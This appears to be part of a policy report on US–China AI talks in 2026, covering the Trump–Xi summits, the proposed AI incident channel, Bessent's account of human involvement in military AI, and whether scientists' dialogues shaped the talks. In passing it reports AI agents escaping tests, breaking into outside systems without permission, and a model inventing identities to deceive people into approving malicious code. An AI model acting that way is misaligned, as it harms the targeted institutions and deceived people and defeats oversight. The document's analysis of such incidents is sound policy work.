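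Trump responded to the September call for an AI slowdown within two days. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI" wins, according to Stanciuc's paraphrase in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

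These remarks are hard to reconcile with what his government did in June, and with the AI dialogue it announced with China later in September. The best explanation is probably that the administration worries more about who has powerful AI than about AI itself. On that view, Washington should keep Mythos away from hackers and foreign spies, but slowing down American companies would only help China. Garekar (2026) also emphasises the race with China in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and reports that Trump's allies consider fears about AI overblown or self-serving.

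Sacks has made the second accusation most often. He says Anthropic wants "regulatory capture", in which a company gets the government to write rules that suit it and burden its competitors. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

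It is reasonable to suspect large AI companies of supporting regulation to hold back smaller rivals, because they can afford compliance staff and start-ups often can't. But the actual proposals fit this suspicion less well. When Sacks attacked Anthropic for supporting California's AI law in 2025, Amodei answered that the law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Decoder. A rule that delays the strongest models would also affect their developers first, including Anthropic.

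Companies disagree about which policies benefit them. The best-documented corporate lobbying of 2026 delayed and weakened a government review of AI models. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's argument for regulation as self-interested should dismiss Zuckerberg's argument against it for the same reason.

### Why the scientists had better access in Beijing

Neither Trump's June order nor the Congressional Research Service's briefing on it mentions IDAIS or any other joint statement by American and Chinese scientists. This is only weak evidence that the statements had no influence, because executive orders rarely cite outside experts. But the briefing leaves out the statements even though it discusses the order's background, including earlier agreements with companies and the action against Anthropic.

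Some of the scientists who signed the statements were already advising the Chinese government. Xue Lan, for example, could take a text he had signed in Venice to officials he already knew. The best-known Western signatories had no equivalent position in Washington. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are based in Canada. Russell works in California, but American professors have to compete for officials' attention with companies that can call the president, own the models, and employ most of the people who understand them.

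Elections made this worse. China has had the same leader throughout the period, so an adviser there could spend years on one idea. But American experts who had explained the risk of losing control of AI to Biden's staff had to start again in January 2025 with people who associated the subject with Biden. Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

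Signing alongside foreign laureates gave Chinese experts prestige and helped them argue for a place in international talks. In Washington, however, signing a text written with advisers to the Chinese government could make Americans look naive, especially after Vance's warning about adversaries.

However, better access did not produce stronger rules. No public record shows that the Chinese government has made a company withdraw a model over catastrophic risk. The US government did this in June 2026, but there is no sign that anyone consulted the scientists first.

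### Indirect influence

Defenders of the dialogues can reply that American scientists rarely need to hand a statement to an official to influence policy, because they can testify to Congress, train the people who run AI companies, or alarm voters.

Hinton taught Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed "Pacing the Frontier". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 warning about extinction from AI. Such warnings probably made it easier for employees to see a test escape as a sign of something worse, not just an embarrassing bug.

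But most of this influence does not depend on the dialogues with China. Amodei dates his own work on AI risks to 2016, seven years before IDAIS existed. When he and Altman changed their minds about the pace of development in 2026, they cited rapid progress and a security breach as their reasons. Mythos would still have been able to hack, and the NSA would still have noticed, without any joint meetings with Chinese scientists. The employees' letter is a more plausible case of indirect influence, because the concern it expressed about runaway AI research came from a long tradition of scientific warnings. But the joint statements were only a small and recent part of that tradition.

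Public opinion is harder to assess. In a poll that Kahn cited in May, 87 percent of respondents wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security. Some of Trump's supporters are worried. Amy Kremer, who leads the group Humans First, complained that a ham sandwich faces more regulation than AI, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. People also worry about jobs and data centres, so their support for regulation does not show that they have absorbed the scientists' arguments about losing control.

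The midterm elections may still give those arguments another chance. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms and take control in January. Voters in those elections showed that they were "unhappy about AI", Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Democratic leaders have also called for a bill, although Trump could veto it.

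## The Trump–Xi talks on AI in 2026

While Trump was dismissing calls at home to slow AI down, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was arranging to discuss its dangers with China. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing they agreed to restart official talks on AI, and in Washington they named the talks and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. In Shenzhen, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. The governments have published only a few sentences about any of this, and their accounts don't always match.

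### Beijing, May

Trump's trip to China was the first by a US president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the ministry gave no agenda.

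According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", and he ranked this among the summit's three most important achievements. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a broader subject when he suggested a "race to the top" on safety and advised both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

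Taken literally, Bessent's aim would be hard for China to accept, because anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. MacCarthy and Schonander warned in July that Beijing would see any pressure on open models as an indirect way to hold back Chinese companies.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. In the meantime, China was rumoured to be sending Cai Qi, a member of the Party's seven-man top committee. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that a politician of that rank would face American technicians, and that the two sides would talk past each other as they had in Geneva in 2024. In the end, the trade negotiators took up the subject.

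### New York and Washington, September

The first exchange took place in New York, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent was there to discuss trade with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and their teams also talked about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive". In diplomatic language, "candid" usually means that the two sides disagreed. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security.

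In public, Trump sounded opposed to new controls on AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, 24 September, he posted that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

A few hours later Xi stood next to Trump at the White House and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed Silicon Valley's warnings that AI could threaten humanity. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by China's account, Xi told Trump in their private talks that the countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI.

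At the end of the visit, the governments published almost the same text on AI. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version is in the Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
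| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | Bessent: a "protocol" on best practices, to keep models from non-state actors | An "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, with no stated agenda |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
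| Shenzhen, November | Bessent: humans must be involved in major military decisions | Xi: the countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

The dialogue has two names because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence". The White House said that he and Xi had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese ministry still wrote "AI" throughout. The American name is misleading because researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and the dialogue is evidently about AI in general.

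More importantly, the September texts no longer mention non-state actors. They promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", which could include almost anything. For example, China could use the word "benefits" to bring up access to American chips. On 28 September, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing described the talks as a way to advance AI. An American official worried about terrorists would probably not have described them that way.

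The AI agreement is seventh of the eight on China's list, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the lease of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

### What the incident channel is for

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two governments would use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Xiao Qian, who helps run Tsinghua's side of the dialogue with Brookings, had warned in May of one such misunderstanding, in which one country mistakes another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

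If a Chinese company's model broke out of a test and got into the computers of an American electricity company, engineers there would see an intrusion from China into the power grid. Washington already accuses Chinese state hackers of such intrusions. A quick call from Beijing might stop the United States from retaliating, if American officials believed it. The scenario is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and MiniMax's M4 model attacked its own developer's systems during tests.

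Neither government has published a definition of an incident. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes two cases from last summer that show why one is needed. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Neither case involved China. If the channel covers only incidents that affect the other country, Washington would not have had to report them, and Beijing would have missed a warning about what its own companies' models might soon do. If it covers all serious misbehaviour, each government would have to tell its main rival about the weaknesses of its best models. Bessent's September proposal, which concerned national security, suggests a scope closer to incidents that affect the other country.

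The September texts also don't name the office that would make or answer a call. Bessent's department has little expertise in judging whether a model has escaped. The NSA or CAISI would be better placed to handle calls for the US, and perhaps the internet regulator or the national computer emergency team for China. Whichever offices they choose, the governments will depend on AI companies to report problems quickly, because a company will usually notice first.

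The channel does not seem to be working yet. In his November speech, Bessent still said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, and there has been no public sign since then that anyone has used it. A separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries was also unfinished in September, when they agreed to conclude it "as soon as possible". Even a finished channel could fail. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

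### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI. It also reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. But Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

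The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate more about the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's opinion, not as an agreement. Elsewhere it says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so the difference in wording is probably deliberate.

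In the September texts, the two governments promised another session of the AI dialogue by the end of November. Neither appears to have announced one, so it is unclear whether it took place. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the session. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". If the November session did not happen, the dialogue has had only one session, held on the margins of a trade negotiation.

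### What Bessent said about military AI

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne published the remarks, reported by Reuters, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

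This would be a considerable agreement, but the evidence for it is one official's spoken account. No written statement released after the talks includes it, and Xinhua's readout does not mention military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

American officials have claimed agreements with Xi before that China didn't confirm. After the May summit, the White House said the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In September, China did list an agreement that Iran should "honor its commitment" not to develop nuclear weapons, which is softer wording than the White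 House's. It listed none on North Korea. When China has not confirmed an American claim, the claim may therefore be true, premature or exaggerated.

China's silence may only reflect a dislike of discussing its armed forces in public. Its readout of the 2024 Lima meeting also left out what the White House reported about military AI. Or Bessent may have been paraphrasing Xi's sentence about human control, which covers military AI along with everything else. In that case, he and Xi might disagree about what the United States and China had promised.

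| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | The same words in both governments' readouts | Bessent's remarks on television |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or only "major" ones, depending on the sentence |
| What humans must do | Keep "control" of the decision | Be "involved" |

The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima statement, but it requires human involvement rather than human control, which is a weaker standard. For example, an officer who approves every target on a computer's list without reading it is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

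Bessent's three sentences also differ in scope. Read literally, the first would forbid an AI system from shooting down an incoming missile on its own, even when a sailor would have no time to react. The second depends on the word "major", which Bessent didn't define. Sinking an aircraft carrier is presumably major, but a country that sent a thousand small drones, each choosing one target, might argue that its attack was not. The third applies only to the launch of an invasion, so it would allow a general to order one and then leave every later decision to machines.

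McGuire argued before the May summit that nuclear weapons were "likely a class of one", because Washington and Beijing would not willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability. He may still be right, even though Bessent's account seems to contradict him, because the wording is so loose that neither military has to give anything up. A real test would be a written sentence in both readouts that ruled out something one of the militaries wanted to do.

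### Why the talks happened

According to McGuire, China had wanted official talks on AI for some time, although he suspects that Beijing's real aim was access to technology. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai, a scholar at a Chinese state academy, called for the talks to be revived. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. The United States changed its position more than China did, after US officials spent 2025 treating AI safety as an obstacle.

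The thaw in US–China relations made the talks possible. After the May summit, CSIS, a Washington think tank, expected four Trump–Xi meetings in 2026 and argued in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* that Xi was trying to prolong the trade truce and gain time. That many meetings would leave both presidents needing things to announce. The thaw also explains why the Treasury secretary was handling AI and why the first exchange was attached to trade talks.

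But the thaw can't fully explain the talks. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, they agreed on a trade truce but did not set up talks on AI. Anthropic announced Mythos between that meeting and the May summit, and MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for the talks. It alarmed China as well. Anthropic let some institutions use the model to repair their software, but none of them were Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the state security ministry, cited Mythos in an essay on why the two countries had to manage the risks together.

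Fear of non-state actors probably determined what the Americans wanted to talk about in May. It explains less well why they wanted to talk at all, because governments had worried for years about terrorists using AI. Mythos made that worry urgent when Trump was about to visit Beijing anyway.

The company leaders' September warnings came too late to cause the May agreement, but they made AI more prominent at the Washington summit. Ten days before the summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the executives' remarks helped set the stage, and Altman and Musk attended the state dinner.

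But the warnings did not clearly persuade either government. Trump called the fear of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help America win. On 23 September, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, and Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, which closely resembles the channel announced two days later. But Bessent and He had already met in New York, so if Bessent made his proposal at that meeting, it did not come from the speeches.

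### Did the scientists play a part?

No US or Chinese official appears to have publicly said whether the scientists' statements or the unofficial dialogues played a role in bringing about the talks. Any influence has to be judged from the order of events and from who was talking to whom.

Roytburg noticed that Xi's line about human control closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". But Xi had used almost the same phrase in July, and Xue Lan's committee had put it into China's ethical norms in 2021. If Xi borrowed the phrase from a scientist, it more likely came from a Chinese adviser than from Bengio.

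The think tank's essay of 13 May is better evidence for Bengio's influence. Besides Mythos, it cited the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, for the claims that AI's abilities were growing fast and that managing the risks had become a global problem. Well-connected Chinese analysts were therefore using a scientists' report during the week of the summit, though Xi's negotiators may not have read the essay. The report also comes from a project that governments set up, not from the IDAIS meetings.

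The incident channel is the most interesting case because Chinese participants in unofficial talks had asked for one. On 12 May, more than four months before the governments agreed to set up the channel, Xiao Qian listed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" among her proposals. On 14 May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting and early warning. The Venice statement of 2024 had contained a more elaborate version.

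Yet according to Bessent, the United States proposed the channel. Xiao and Cai could have made it easier for Beijing to accept, much as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have done with human control of nuclear weapons. They could also have had no influence, since an incident line was an obvious thing to suggest after a summer in which AI agents kept escaping from tests. A definition of "incident" that matched the tripwires in the Venice statement would be much stronger evidence of influence, but there is no definition yet.

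Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs the unofficial dialogue on the digital economy. In October 2025 that dialogue had recommended official talks on AI safety. The speech shows that Bessent considers the committee worth addressing, but he gave it six months after the decision to hold talks, so it is weak evidence of who influenced that decision.

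The talks would probably have happened in 2026 without the scientists, because Mythos and the thaw had given Washington a reason and an opportunity to talk. The scientists and the unofficial dialogues more plausibly affected how prepared each side was, especially in Beijing, where experts had several proposals ready the week Trump arrived.

### What analysts expect

Many analysts expect little from the talks because both countries want to lead in AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI as a source of advantage "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Bessent's remarks support her view. In the interview where he announced the understanding on military AI, he also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against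 "dangerous" Chinese models. Cai wrote from Shanghai that the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become.

McGuire would accept talks if they dealt only with safety and if the United States tightened its export controls at the same time, to give China a reason to bargain. He estimated in the spring that China was eight months behind in AI and that stricter controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months.

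The talks already fail McGuire's first condition, since the governments agreed to discuss benefits as well as risks. The administration has partly met the second. It restricted chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence. Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI. This supports McGuire's view, because Chinese officials had used the Geneva talks to complain about export controls and might have walked out this time. But China made no visible concession. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China is trying to build its own chips. If that continues, American chips will give Washington less to bargain with each year.

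MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. They think bargaining is a mistake, so neither government would ask for anything in return. The first subjects would be hacking, weapons and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure, and export controls would stay off the agenda. This is the most realistic of the proposals, since it needs no verification and little trust. But discussing a dangerous model would not let officials stop a company in the other country from releasing it.

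The consultant Paul Triolo was more ambitious and thought the dialogue could define red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and the use of models by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander replied in July that this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next round. They have been right so far, as the governments have promised a channel for incidents, which is part of what Triolo had in mind, but have not published any red lines for it.

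Chinese experts also have conditions. Cai wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules for assessing risk that the United States had defined alone. Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models could raise this objection, because American and British institutes have published much more about such tests. If the Americans present their methods as the standard, the Chinese delegation may treat the exchange as an inspection.

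Other analysts value the contact itself. CBS News reported that the Washington summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. They work for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that develops crisis communication systems, so they have a professional interest in the idea. It is still sensible, because officials who have already met know whom to call and are more likely to believe what they hear if a model escapes human control.

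Only one session has been confirmed since May, too few to call the talks regular. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.
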